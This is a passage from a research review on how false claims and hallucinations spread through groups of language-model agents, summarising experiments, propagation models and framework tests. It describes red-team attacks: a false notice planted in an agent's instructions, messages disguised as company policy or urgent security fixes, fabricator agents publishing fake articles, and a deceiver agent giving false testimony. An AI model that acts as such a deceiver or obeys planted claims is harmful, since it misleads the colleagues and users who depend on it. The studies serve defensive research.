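| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 48% | 69% |
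| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% | 99% |

GPT-5 recovered almost all its correct answers once the messages were gone and it had only its own summary. Claude 3.5 Haiku recovered few of its own, and Llama 3.1 8B did worse from memory than it had during the discussion. Depending on the model, then, writing a memory can filter out a false claim or entrench it.

Xu and colleagues also report persistence after role-based discussions, but two of their tables contradict each other. In one, GPT-5 lost only 1.67% of its correct answers. It had got 17.63% of the questions wrong alone, so its total error rate could be at most about 19%. The other table gives 39.33%.

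Dividing the work into roles made groups more persuasive for 9 of the 13 models when the models answered at once. In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked how many tails humans have. It still answered "none" after a generic discussion that promoted three tails, but answered "three" after a role-based discussion. Its memory of the role-based discussion recorded that humans have no visible tails, but also that the "collective expert testimony" supported three. The model had counted one source several times, since all the agents had instructions to argue for the same answer and the later ones had read the earlier messages.

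Models often gave up correct answers even on subjects they knew well. Alone, they got only 9.4% of the general knowledge questions wrong, but generic groups made them give up 48% of their correct answers. Larger models weren't always more resistant. Xu and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3 model gave up 89.3% of its correct answers in at least one of the four conditions, while the largest gave up 92.2%.

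A single misleading agent produced a shift rate of about 37% in GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the rate levelled off at roughly 56% with seven. Role-based groups were most persuasive with six agents. With nine or more, the models made fewer mistakes than they had alone, which Xu and colleagues attribute to suspicion of such a well-coordinated group. But the mix and order of the roles also changed as the groups grew, so size might not be the only reason.

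These rates probably overstate how easily agents give in during ordinary work. The other agents were all trying to mislead the model, and the answer format left it no room to write out its reasoning. Xu and colleagues lowered the rates considerably with prompts that made the model commit to its own answer first or question the group's motives. But the models also had the advantage of already knowing the right answers. Agents in the Village often have no answer of their own to defend, for example when they have never looked for a mailing list.

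### When doubt helps and when it hurts

Anthropic tested newer models in August 2026. In one experiment, a listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't see. Its only information came from four scripted scouts, each reporting on part of the world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered for the decisions, and nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable. The listener could still discover the liar, because the scouts' reports overlapped and a false report would sooner or later contradict an honest one.

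Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple rules: trust every report, or ignore a scout once two others have contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell as low as 0.62, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Newer models generally came closer to the second rule.

The other experiment rewarded trust in a single source. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option. Each agent also had facts of its own, and these pointed decisively to the right one. Psychologists call this arrangement a "hidden profile". The agents discussed the options and then voted.

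Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% they would have achieved by tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

Suppose an agent accepts a surprising report only if a colleague backs it up. This rule works well with the scouts. If one scout reports that a road is clear and two others report that it is blocked, the agent ignores the first report and avoids the road. In a hiring discussion, the same rule could lead the group to the wrong choice. If only one agent knows that the favoured candidate has just accepted another job, nobody else can back it up, and the group will discard the fact that should decide the matter. A more trusting agent would use that fact but would also believe the lying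 scout. For this reason, Anthropic argues that making agents more sceptical or more trusting of every report fixes one problem but worsens the other.

The agent needs to know where the agreement came from. Scouts who each saw the same road provide separate evidence about it, but three colleagues who favour a candidate because they read the same three facts provide no more evidence than one colleague who read them. An agent that traced claims to their sources could reject the liar and still listen to the lone colleague. According to Anthropic, every model it tested understands in the abstract that consensus isn't necessarily evidence, but the models don't act on this unless prompted.

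A group of agents can get the answer wrong because the agent with the decisive fact doesn't share it, or because the others ignore it. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) separated these possibilities in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. They built 65 hidden-profile tasks and tested 15 models, mostly from 2025. The groups reached 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts.

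In one task, agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that one town has hotels with supplies and that a bridge leads there. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The agents need both facts to rule the town out.

When Li and colleagues made every agent share all its information in its first message, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could use the decisive facts but usually failed to share them. People do this too. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 review of hidden-profile studies in which human groups spent much more time discussing information they all had than information only one member had.

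Li and colleagues also tried to add doubt by instructing one agent in a group of four to dissent. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. They used only three tasks, so the exact figures may not hold on other tasks. Still, a dissenter who objects without adding facts can apparently disrupt a group whose members were already sharing facts.

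When a claim is false, the evidence that nobody shares may be a failed search. If one agent has looked for the mailing list and found nothing, but its colleagues are already discussing whom to email first, it may join in without mentioning the search. The group then keeps believing the list exists, even though one member has evidence against it.

### How discussion loses the facts that would refute a claim

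Evidence can drop out of a discussion even after agents share it. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split 1,044 news stories and 710 moral dilemmas into short, checkable facts. They labelled a fact "critical" if leaving it out could change how someone judged the issue. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position, yes or no, on a question about the issue. After each of three rounds of discussion, a language model recorded which facts still appeared in the agents' messages.

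By the end, up to 72% of the critical facts had disappeared. Discussion caused most of the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents discussed news stories and could all read one another's messages, they lost 67.8% of the critical facts after three rounds. When they wrote three rounds of messages without reading one another's, they lost 19.2%. Newer models lost less in the same kind of discussion, but Gemini 3 still lost 35.1% and Qwen 3.5 lost 28.3%.

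A fact counted as lost if no agent's latest message contained it, so an agent might still have had it in its context. But a colleague who reads only the latest messages would not see it, and an agent that later writes its memory file from the group's conclusion would probably leave it out.

The facts that survived tended to be more general. On a scale from 1 for fine detail to 5 for highly compressed information, they averaged 2.73, compared with 2.33 for the facts that disappeared. The difference is modest, but it makes false claims harder to refute, because refutations are often specific, like the failed search that was missing from the later volunteer-list note.

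True facts can also give a false picture when other facts have been lost. Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether the remaining facts supported a misleading account of each news story. The facts that at least one agent still mentioned did so in 58.4% of cases, and the facts that all the agents still mentioned, which they might regard as their common ground, did so in 89.8%.

As fewer facts remained, the agents' positions moved closer together. In 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and on who could read whose messages, the group's final majority matched the answer the model gave when asked alone. Some of the agreement may therefore have come from the agents' shared training rather than from anything they learned from one another. Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but barely changed how many facts remained.

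Discussion also led to wrong answers. Wan and colleagues chose moral cases that a single model judged correctly when it had all the facts, and groups of agents got 19.2% of them wrong. They attribute the errors to lost facts, but the agents may also have deferred to one another. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

In a final test, one agent received misinformation about a news story and argued for the opposite position, while the others received true facts. GPT-4.1 recognised all of the misinformation when it could read the full story. But when GPT-4.1 agents each had only some of the facts and discussed the story in groups, 58.9% of the groups' final outputs contained the misinformation. Of the groups that picked it up early, only 12.6% had dropped it by the end. After three rounds, the agents' messages contained 19.3% of the critical facts.

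## When a false claim spreads through a group and when it dies out

A false claim keeps spreading if each agent that adopts it passes it on, on average, to more than one other agent. A simple formula illustrates this:

$$\text{new adopters per adopter} = \text{readers} \times \text{chance of adoption} \times \text{chance that no check comes first}$$

Suppose each agent that adopts a false claim sends it to five others. There is a 40% chance that someone checks the claim and stops it before any of them adopt it. Otherwise, each of the five has a 50% chance of adopting it. Each adopter then produces 5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.5 new adopters on average, so the claim spreads. If the chance of a check rises to 70%, the average falls to 0.75 and the claim dies out. The tipping point is a 60% chance of a check, where each adopter produces an average of one new adopter.

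A claim that dies out can still mislead a small group. If each agent that adopts the claim convinces 0.75 others on average, it reaches an average of four agents before it stops, including the one that made it up. The AI Village had only four agents when o3 announced its mailing list.

### Who reads whom

In a group chat, everyone reads every message, so a larger group has more readers who might check a claim. Suppose each reader has a 10% chance of looking for the mailing list and reporting the result before anyone adopts the claim. The chance that at least one reader does this is 41% with five readers and 88% with twenty. The formula then gives about 1.5 new adopters per adopter in the smaller chat and 1.2 in the larger one. But the larger group loses this advantage if the agents leave the checking to one another or don't post what they find.

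If only the next agent in a chain reads each agent's work, an agent that adopts a false claim can pass it to at most one other, so the claim would eventually die out in an endless chain. But real chains are short, and the last agent usually writes the final product. If a claim starts with the first agent and has a 90% chance of surviving each handoff, it has a 66% chance of reaching the fifth.

A coordinator gives tasks to workers, who report back to it and don't read one another's messages. Only the coordinator therefore reads a worker's false claim. If the coordinator accepts the claim and repeats it in its instructions, every worker reads it.

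### A model of propagation

Xie and colleagues model the spread of a claim round by round, much as an epidemic model tracks an infection. An agent's probability of holding the claim in the next round is:

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j\in\mathcal{N}(i)}\bigl(1-\beta\, s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

- $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the claim in round $t$.
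- $\delta$ is the chance that an adopter drops the claim in a given round, whether through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check.
- $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of agents whose messages agent $i$ reads.
- $\beta$ is the chance that one adopter's message converts a reader in one round.
- $\prod$ means that the terms for all these agents are multiplied together.

The term before the plus sign covers an agent that already held the claim and kept it, and the term after it covers an agent that adopts the claim in this round. Each adopter that agent $i$ reads tries once per round to convert it, and the product is the probability that all these attempts fail.

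For a group chat of four agents, Xie and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at 0.26 and $\delta$ at 0.10. If one agent starts with the claim, coverage is 25%. After one round, that agent still holds the claim with probability 0.90 and each of the others holds it with probability 0.26, so expected coverage is 42%. It reaches 57% a round later and eventually levels off at about 84%. In the actual runs, final coverage was 76%.

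The model treats each message as an independent attempt, even if the senders copied one another. This makes sense if agents count confirmations without checking where they came from, but the model would overstate the spread among agents that recognise copies.

To tell early on whether a claim will grow, Xie and colleagues simplify the equation for the stage when few agents hold it. Each round then multiplies the expected number of adopters by roughly $1-\delta+\beta\rho(A)$. Here $A$ is a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere, and $\rho(A)$ is its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. It measures how fast the number of routes through the network multiplies with each step. The claim grows if:

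$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

In a group chat of four, every message has three readers, so $\rho(A)$ is 3. With a coordinator and three workers, a claim passes from one worker to the coordinator and then to all three workers. Its reach triples every two steps, so $\rho(A)$ is $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. In the group chat above, $\beta\rho(A)$ is 0.78, far above the 0.10 needed for growth. Agents would have to drop the claim almost eight times as often to stop it from spreading.

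The ratio $\beta\rho(A)/\delta$ corresponds to the number of new adopters per adopter in the simple formula. It is much higher here, at 7.8, because an adopter repeats the claim every round until dropping it, which takes ten rounds on average when $\delta$ is 0.10.

The criterion fails for one-way chains. Nothing returns to an earlier agent, so $\rho(A)$ is zero and the criterion predicts no growth. But a claim can still travel the whole length of a short chain, and coverage reached 92% in a chain of five agents.

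The evidence for the model itself is also thin. Xie and colleagues fitted $\beta$ and $\delta$ to average coverage in groups of five agents that passed on a random codeword, with only four points per curve. The agents almost never dropped the codeword, which is unsurprising because it made no claim they could check. On runs with actual false claims, the model's typical error was about 17 percentage points of coverage. Xie and colleagues describe the criterion as a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

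### Six frameworks and three weaknesses

Xie and colleagues also tested six software frameworks for connecting agents. They ran LangChain and MetaGPT as chains, AutoGen and CAMEL as group chats, and CrewAI and LangGraph with a coordinator. Each group had three or four agents, including one reviewer. The researchers planted their outdated notice about a data source in one agent's system instructions, the standing orders from its operator.

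The notice spread to every agent in every run in five of the six frameworks. In LangChain, it reached 89% of agents on average. Xie and colleagues call this weakness "cascade amplification". A reviewer didn't reliably stop the spread, perhaps because several agents had already built on the notice by the time the reviewer saw their work.

They also found that the starting point matters. When the notice started with the coordinator, it spread to the whole group in both CrewAI and LangGraph. When it started with a worker, the infection rate was only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. This gap is larger than the model suggests. With three workers, a claim that starts with the coordinator should have only about 1.7 times the early momentum of one that starts with a worker. Workers probably believed the coordinator more readily than it believed them, and a single value of $\beta$ can't represent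 that difference.

Xie and colleagues also report "consensus inertia", meaning that a group becomes harder to correct as it builds on an error. They intervened at step two, four or six, by which point 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 contaminated rounds had accumulated, respectively. A later correction therefore has more work to undo. But the count would rise even if agents accepted every correction immediately, so it doesn't show that they resisted.

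Planting the notice in an agent's instructions gave it unusual authority. In separate tests, Xie and colleagues sent a false claim as an ordinary message, and how often it spread depended heavily on its wording. A bare statement of the claim rarely reached the group's final output, although it did so in 46.7% of runs when MetaGPT agents worked on maths problems. When the message presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it reached the final output in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% of runs in CrewAI.

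CrewAI and LangGraph both used a coordinator, yet LangGraph almost always passed the disguised claims on. So how well a claim spreads depends on the shape of the network, how the software routes messages, and whether the claim sounds like something the agents should obey.

### Confidence, disagreement and position

Where Xie and colleagues use a single $\beta$ for a whole group, Jamshidi lets the chance of adoption vary with the claim and with the two agents involved. The probability that agent $i$ adopts claim $k$ from agent $j$ is:

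$$P_{ij} = \sigma\bigl(w_1 c_{j,k} - w_2 D_{ij} + w_3 S_{ij}\bigr)$$

Here $c_{j,k}$ is the confidence of agent $j$ in the claim, $D_{ij}$ is how much agents $i$ and $j$ disagree, and $S_{ij}$ is the influence agent $j$ has on agent $i$ through its place in the network. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set the importance of each factor, and the function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability.

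As an invented example, let all three weights be 2, disagreement 0.3 and influence 0.2. The probability of adoption is then 0.83 if the speaker's confidence is 0.9, and 0.65 if it is 0.4. The formula doesn't include whether the claim is true, so a false claim spreads as well as a true one if agents state it with the same confidence. If an agent drops a hedge when repeating a claim, the next agent is more likely to adopt it.

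Jamshidi's model also allows for new hallucinations in every round, whereas Xie and colleagues follow a single claim from its first appearance. Jamshidi's "reproduction number" is the sum of the probabilities $P_{ij}$ for all pairs of agents, divided by the number of agents. Errors should grow when this number is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1.

In Jamshidi's experiments, six agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. In most conditions, an attacker injected false claims or corrupted the agents' fact-checker. In the table, growth is the rate of hallucinated claims in the last round divided by the rate in the first round.

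| Network under attack | Growth in errors | Reproduction number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ring, where each agent has few neighbours | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| Everyone reads everyone | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| A few agents with many connections | 1.45 | 1.21 |

Errors grew most where a few well-connected agents could pass them on to many others, which fits the findings on coordinators. The share of hallucinated claims also rose with group size, from 9.4% with three agents to 15.7% with twelve, and with discussion length, from 8.2% after one round to 16.1% after ten.

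Errors grew in the ring even though the reproduction number was below 1, which is a problem for the theory. New hallucinations in later rounds could explain this. If so, an operator can't predict from the number alone whether errors will increase.

Errors didn't grow when nobody injected anything. One of Jamshidi's tables gives a growth factor of 0.94, a slight decline, and another gives 1.00. The reproduction number without an attack differs more, at 0.34 in one table and 0.04 in another. The exact values therefore deserve little weight, but both reproduction numbers are well below the threshold for growth.

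### Claims that agents can search for

In both models, claims travel through messages. Yu and colleagues also let claims travel through each agent's private memory and a simulated web that every agent could search. Most of their groups had one fabricator and five honest agents. The fabricator began by sending a message and publishing an article in support of a false claim.

In each of the ten rounds that followed, the agents searched the web for the claim, read their neighbours' latest messages, stated their position and rewrote their memories. The fabricator then published another article, and so did every honest agent that had accepted the claim. In later rounds, a search could therefore return articles by agents that had been misled.

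Yu and colleagues ran the test in three kinds of network: one where every agent read all the others, a branching tree, and two loosely linked communities. The table gives averages across the three networks for eight of the ten models.

| Model | Accepted when asked alone | Accepted after ten rounds | Claims that all five agents accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% | 92.5% |
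| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 85.0% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0% | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 67.5% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% | 37.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% | 31.8% |

The three models released in 2026, in the bottom rows, accepted the fewest claims, but each still accepted between a third and a half. Usually either the whole group accepted a claim or almost nobody did. With Claude Sonnet 5, all five honest agents accepted 31.8% of the claims, which accounts for most of the 35.1% average acceptance rate.

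In these tests, the fabricator ran on the same model as the agents it tried to persuade. Yu and colleagues also tried a weaker fabricator, Qwen3-8B, on a sample of 100 claims in the network where all agents read each other. Claude Opus 5's acceptance rate was 10.0% with this fabricator, compared with 47.2% when Opus 5 was also the fabricator. For GPT-5.5, the rate was 30.6% instead of 52.3%. The newer models' high acceptance rates therefore seem to result in good part from their skill at writing convincing fabrications.

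The shape of the network made little difference to how many agents eventually accepted a claim. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was between 84.4% and 85.6% in all three networks, although Claude Opus 5 varied more, from 33.7% to 47.2%. Yu and colleagues found a likely reason when they gave Qwen3-8B only one source of information at a time. The model accepted 85.0% of claims with web search alone, 27.5% with conversation alone and 6.6% with memory alone. Restricting which agents can message each other therefore offers little protection when they can all find the same false article.

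Even when only the fabricator published articles and the misled agents did not, Qwen3-8B accepted 83.1% of claims. In a test without discussion, acceptance was 88.1% with just one fabricated article among ten search results. The claims were about invented things that the genuine web pages didn't mention, so a search could find support but no direct refutation. An agent looking for a mailing list in a shared folder is in a better position, because an empty folder is evidence that the list isn't there.

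The agents often accepted claims that contradicted basic knowledge. Across four Qwen models, the acceptance rate was 97.8% for highly plausible claims and still 82.4% for impossible ones. Acceptance varied more by subject, with rates of 98.1% in commerce and 72.4% in mathematics. One Gemini 2.5 Flash agent did reject a supposed "largest prime", citing Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes.

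A Claude Sonnet 5 agent mistook repetition for evidence when it assessed a claim that Amazon had an internal division called Project Bindweed. In the first round, the agent found one article about the division and said it was uncertain because nothing corroborated the article. In the next round, it found two articles making the same claim, called them independent sources, accepted the claim and published a third article repeating it.

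Agents also used what they had accepted when making recommendations. After the discussions, Yu and colleagues asked them, for example, to recommend three members of a band to follow, without mentioning the invented member. When agents answered from what they had already seen, the invented name appeared in 15.3% of answers from Claude Opus 5, 35.5% from GPT-5.5 and 75.8% from Qwen3-32B.

Yu and colleagues tested whether beliefs outlast their source by removing the fabricator at round five and leaving its articles online. They ran this test only on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, two small models from 2025 and 2024. By round ten, acceptance had changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility. The agents had little reason to change their minds, since they kept their memories and could still find the articles. The test shows that removing a source isn't enough to end a false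 belief, but it doesn't show that agents would keep believing the claim if the articles were also removed.

### One false witness

The agents in *When Truth Is Distributed* had better evidence. In each of 120 stories, five characters moved an object between containers. Each agent played one character and knew only what that character had seen. No agent could be sure where the object ended up, but together they had seen enough to work it out.

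Two of the five agents had seen the object's last move. Both reported it truthfully in honest runs, but in deceptive runs one gave a false account, for example by adding a later move that returned the object to its previous place. The agents read one another's testimony and discussed it for three rounds, voting privately along the way. They could also vote "unknown".

The researchers ran every story both ways with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok-4.5, all using little or no step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the final votes of the four agents that never lied.

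| Outcome | Honest runs | Runs with one deceiver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes for the true location | 75.0% | 24.4% |
| Groups with a majority for the true location | 72.5% | 14.2% |
| Groups with a majority for the deceiver's location | 4.4% | 43.3% |
| Groups with no consensus | 22.5% | 42.2% |

One deceiver cut votes for the truth by about 51 percentage points. This drop overstates how badly the agents reasoned, because "unknown" was a reasonable answer in the deceptive runs. The agents knew that one participant might be unreliable but not which one, and the evidence fitted both the true location and the false one. The rise in majorities for the false location, from 4.4% to 43.3%, better measures how often groups were misled.

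Most of the damage came at the first exchange, when the agents had read the testimony but not yet discussed it. A smaller share of groups had a true majority in deceptive runs than in honest ones, and by then this gap had reached about 85% of its final size. Discussion then moved the two kinds of run further apart, raising the share of groups with a true majority by 10.8 percentage points in honest runs and the share with a false majority by 15.8 points in deceptive runs.

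In every story, at least one honest agent had last seen the object at the false location, before the final move, so its truthful report seemed to support the deceiver. A random error might not have had this support.

False testimony also spread further from its source, measured by the number of steps between an original testimony and the statements that relied on it. Among agents that had picked up only one of the two accounts, the false account averaged 2.66 steps by the third round and the true one 1.33. Agents relying on the true account mostly went back to the witness, while the false account passed from agent to agent.

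A deceiver could mislead a group without staying for the discussion. In a follow-up with GPT-5.5, one of the two key witnesses left before the discussion. When it left without testifying, 93 of the 120 groups still reached a true majority, so the others had enough evidence without it. When it gave false testimony and then left, the share of groups reaching a true majority fell by 47 percentage points, to about the same level as when the deceiver took part throughout.

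### Planted errors and unprompted ones

All four studies planted false claims on purpose. Two of them also report what groups did when nobody planted anything.

| Study | What the researchers planted | Groups with nothing planted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xie and colleagues | A notice in one agent's instructions, or a single false message | No results on spread |
| Jamshidi | False claims from one or two agents, or a corrupted fact-checker | Errors shrank slightly or stayed level |
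| Yu and colleagues | A fabricator that promoted a claim throughout | No results on spread |
| *When Truth Is Distributed* | One deceiver's false testimony | 16 of 360 groups had a majority for the false location |

An honest agent can't tell from a colleague's message whether the colleague lied or made a mistake, so the findings on how lies spread should partly apply to hallucinations. The deceiver's early departure made little difference, so a hallucination may also spread without an agent that keeps arguing for it.

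The studies are a poor guide to how often an unprompted error spreads. A fabricator writes to persuade and keeps producing new support, while an agent that hallucinates a contact list may never mention it again. Xie and colleagues sent bare false messages, which resemble such an error more closely than a notice in an agent's instructions does, and these messages usually failed to spread. But planting a claim with one agent doesn't test what happens when several agents on the same model make the same mistake independently.

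The number of shared false beliefs in a group also depends on how many false claims its agents make. If they make ten a day and only one in twenty spreads through the group, the group still gains a new shared false belief every two days on average.

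## Groups of agents compared with a single agent

Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks in 2025 convinced that faulty software had trapped it. According to Tekofsky, it was clicking in the wrong places. The belief came from these misclicks, not from another agent's message. Because a single agent can stay confused for a long time, a long-lived false belief in a group doesn't show that the group made things worse.

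### Why confusion might grow faster in a group

More agents make more mistakes. If each agent has a 2% chance of making a false claim in a session, the chance that at least one of ten agents does so is:

$$1-(1-0.02)^{10} \approx 0.18$$

But ten agents also do ten sessions' worth of work. A single agent that works for ten sessions has the same 18% chance of making a false claim. Larger groups therefore produce more false claims per day but not necessarily more per unit of work.

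*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives an upper limit on how often a group fails when its agents work separately and make independent errors. If any single error spoils the final result, a group of $n$ agents fails at most $n$ times as often as one agent. A coordinator that catches errors lowers this limit. In the example above, catching half of the errors reduces the failure rate from 18% to about 10%.

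The events that follow a false claim may matter more than the claim itself. A single agent has only its own note to support the claim, while an agent in a group also reads colleagues' replies, which look like extra evidence even when they only repeat the claim. But a single agent's notes can also accumulate and have a similar effect. During a contest to sell merchandise, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept recording interface errors in its memory and came to expect its next misclick to be another software bug.

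A group also stores the claim in more places. Suppose each agent has a 90% chance of removing the claim from its memory file after a correction. A single agent then has a 10% chance of keeping it. With ten agents, the chance that at least one keeps it is 65%, and any agent that keeps it can later repeat it to the others.

Finally, agents may leave checking to one another. Suppose a single agent has a 50% chance of checking a claim, but each of ten agents has only a 5% chance because it expects another to do it. The chance that at least one of them checks is then about 40%, lower than for the single agent.

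### Why a group might do better

An agent that hasn't seen how a colleague reached a conclusion may notice that the conclusion doesn't follow. This advantage is easy to lose in a group chat, where everyone reads a claim as soon as someone posts it. By the time an agent checks the claim, the agent already expects it to be true.

Using different models in a group can also help, because they are less likely to invent the same thing. A group can assign one agent only to open the files that the other agents mention. A single agent could set aside the same number of actions for checking, but its context would still contain the reasoning behind the mistake.

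So there are plausible arguments on both sides. Which effects are larger is a matter for experiments.

### One false passage, alone and in a debate

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with groups in which no agent was trying to deceive. The researchers gave some agents a short false passage, presented as extra information. The agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B from 2024, GPT-OSS-120B from 2025 or GLM-4.7-Flash. They answered commonsense puzzles, moral questions and multi-step factual questions.

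A false passage relevant to the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant passages and meaningless filler usually changed accuracy by no more than 6 points. For the group tests, Becker and colleagues kept only the passages that two other models judged to support the wrong answer. These passages were more misleading than average, so the group results apply to unusually effective misinformation.

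Each group had three agents, and between zero and three of them read the passage. They debated for up to five turns and then either voted or took the last speaker's answer as the group's consensus. To isolate the effect of debate, Becker and colleagues also had the same model answer three times independently and took the majority answer. The model was shown the passage for as many of those answers as there were agents in the group who had read it.

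On the commonsense puzzles, one misinformed agent caused only 25% to 28% of the loss in accuracy that occurred when all three agents had read the passage. Debate did not limit the loss. With one misinformed agent, it was never significantly better than the independent answers, and on moral questions voting after a debate was 7 to 12 points worse.

An invented example shows how a group can resist misinformation without any discussion. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time normally and 30% of the time after reading a false passage. If three agents answer independently, the majority is right this often:

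| Agents that read the false passage | Majority is right |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 97.2% |
| 1 | 86.4% |
| 2 | 46.8% |
| 3 | 21.6% |

When one agent in a group of three is misinformed, the other two usually outvote it. But if all three are misinformed, the group is right less often than a single misinformed agent, which would be right 30% of the time.

Whether a group is safer than a single agent therefore depends on how the false passage reaches it. If each agent has a one-in-three chance of reading the passage, a single agent is right 70% of the time. A group of three is right 78% of the time if its agents come across the passage independently. This falls to 72% if they all read the same shared folder, so that either all of them see the passage or none do, and a group chat is closer to this second case.

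Debate helped when most of the agents had read the passage. Compared with independent answers, a vote after debate made GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B up to 24 points more accurate, and consensus made them up to 29 points more accurate. Llama 3.3 improved only in some cases. Extra thinking may explain part of the improvement, since a debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens (pieces of text a model processes) and the independent answers used 900 to 4,800. Even so, when all three agents had read the passage, a debating group was 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single agent that hadn't read it.

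When an uninformed agent disagreed with a colleague, it switched to the colleague's answer no more often if the colleague was misinformed than if the colleague was also uninformed. But misinformed agents disagreed with their colleagues much more often, which gave them more chances to win someone over. The group was also more likely to adopt a lone misinformed agent's answer when that agent spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

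Becker and colleagues also ran the commonsense puzzles with five agents. Accuracy fell as more agents were misinformed, from 75–87% with none to 37–58% with all five, depending on the model and how the group decided. Only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that started out wrong had the right answer by their last turn, so the majority mostly outvoted these agents without persuading them. Outvoting is enough for a quiz question, but in the Village the outvoted agent would go back to its own computer and keep acting on the false claim.

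### A chain that removed errors and facts

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors shrank as text passed from one agent to the next. The first agent wrote about a topic such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire, and each later agent revised the text after reading all the earlier versions. The experiment used 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, for a total of 1,250 responses.

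Each response was split into short factual claims and given a hallucination score between 0 and 1, based on a comparison with reference facts and a language model's judgement. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell, from 78.9% to 76.9%.

Part of the improvement comes from a difference between models. The averages show that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. Llama's average score matches the three-agent chains' final score to six decimal places. A lower final score could therefore mean that Llama 3 70B writes text that scores better, whether or not it corrects the earlier agents.

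A separate test with the models in different orders suggests that the chain helped. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first but 0.33 or 0.34 when it went last. So reading two earlier drafts lowered its score by roughly 0.08 to 0.09, which is more than half of the 0.15 drop in the main experiment.

A single model achieved some of that gain by revising its own draft, scoring 0.371, compared with 0.418 for a single response. Looking up documents before answering gave the highest accuracy of any method, including the chain.

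### What the hallucination score misses

A lower hallucination score doesn't have to mean that an agent replaced false claims with true ones. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
| --- | --- |
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The hallucination remained | 21.3% |
| The hallucination became weaker | 19.4% |
| The next agent deleted it | 11.4% |
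| The hallucination became stronger | 7.3% |
| The next agent spoiled or removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| The meaning changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Deleting a doubtful claim or making a claim vaguer lowers the score. If an agent changes "the list has 93 names" to "the list may have many names", the text contains less that could be wrong, but a reader may still look for the list. These edits can remove true details, which helps explain why accuracy fell too.

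The score is also an average over all the claims in a response, so it can't show whether the most damaging false claim survived. A chain could remove nine harmless errors and keep the false statement that a mailing list exists. Its score would improve, but the next agent would still waste time on the list.

Other measures can make a group look worse than it is. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdrew an earlier finding that agents spread errors to one another when they shared all their work. In the experiment, three agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. A judge model gave the agents a hallucination rate of 28.9% when they worked separately and 55.4% when they read one another's output.

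The judge had counted any mention of the wrong city as a hallucination, even in sentences that pointed out the mistake. Rodrigues had three other models relabel the outputs, separating claims an agent made itself from claims it attributed to someone else. The rate of errors that agents asserted themselves was 12.5% without sharing and 10.4% with it, which isn't a clear difference. Of 50 outputs that other agents wrote after reading the booking agent's messages, 49 attributed the wrong city to another agent or source, and one gave only the right city.

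These colleagues were well placed to resist, because their own instructions didn't contain the wrong city and their task included an instruction to flag discrepancies. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025. With the older Llama 3.3 70B, 2 of 40 such outputs did assert the wrong city. Rodrigues published the new labels before any human had checked them. Later tests showed a small increase or a small decrease, depending on how many judges had to agree.

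### How both results can hold

Becker and colleagues planted a false passage that favoured a particular wrong answer. Jamshidi and colleagues planted nothing in their main experiment, so the errors were the first model's own mistakes. The topics were also well known, and a later agent could recognise many of the mistakes because of what it had learned in training.

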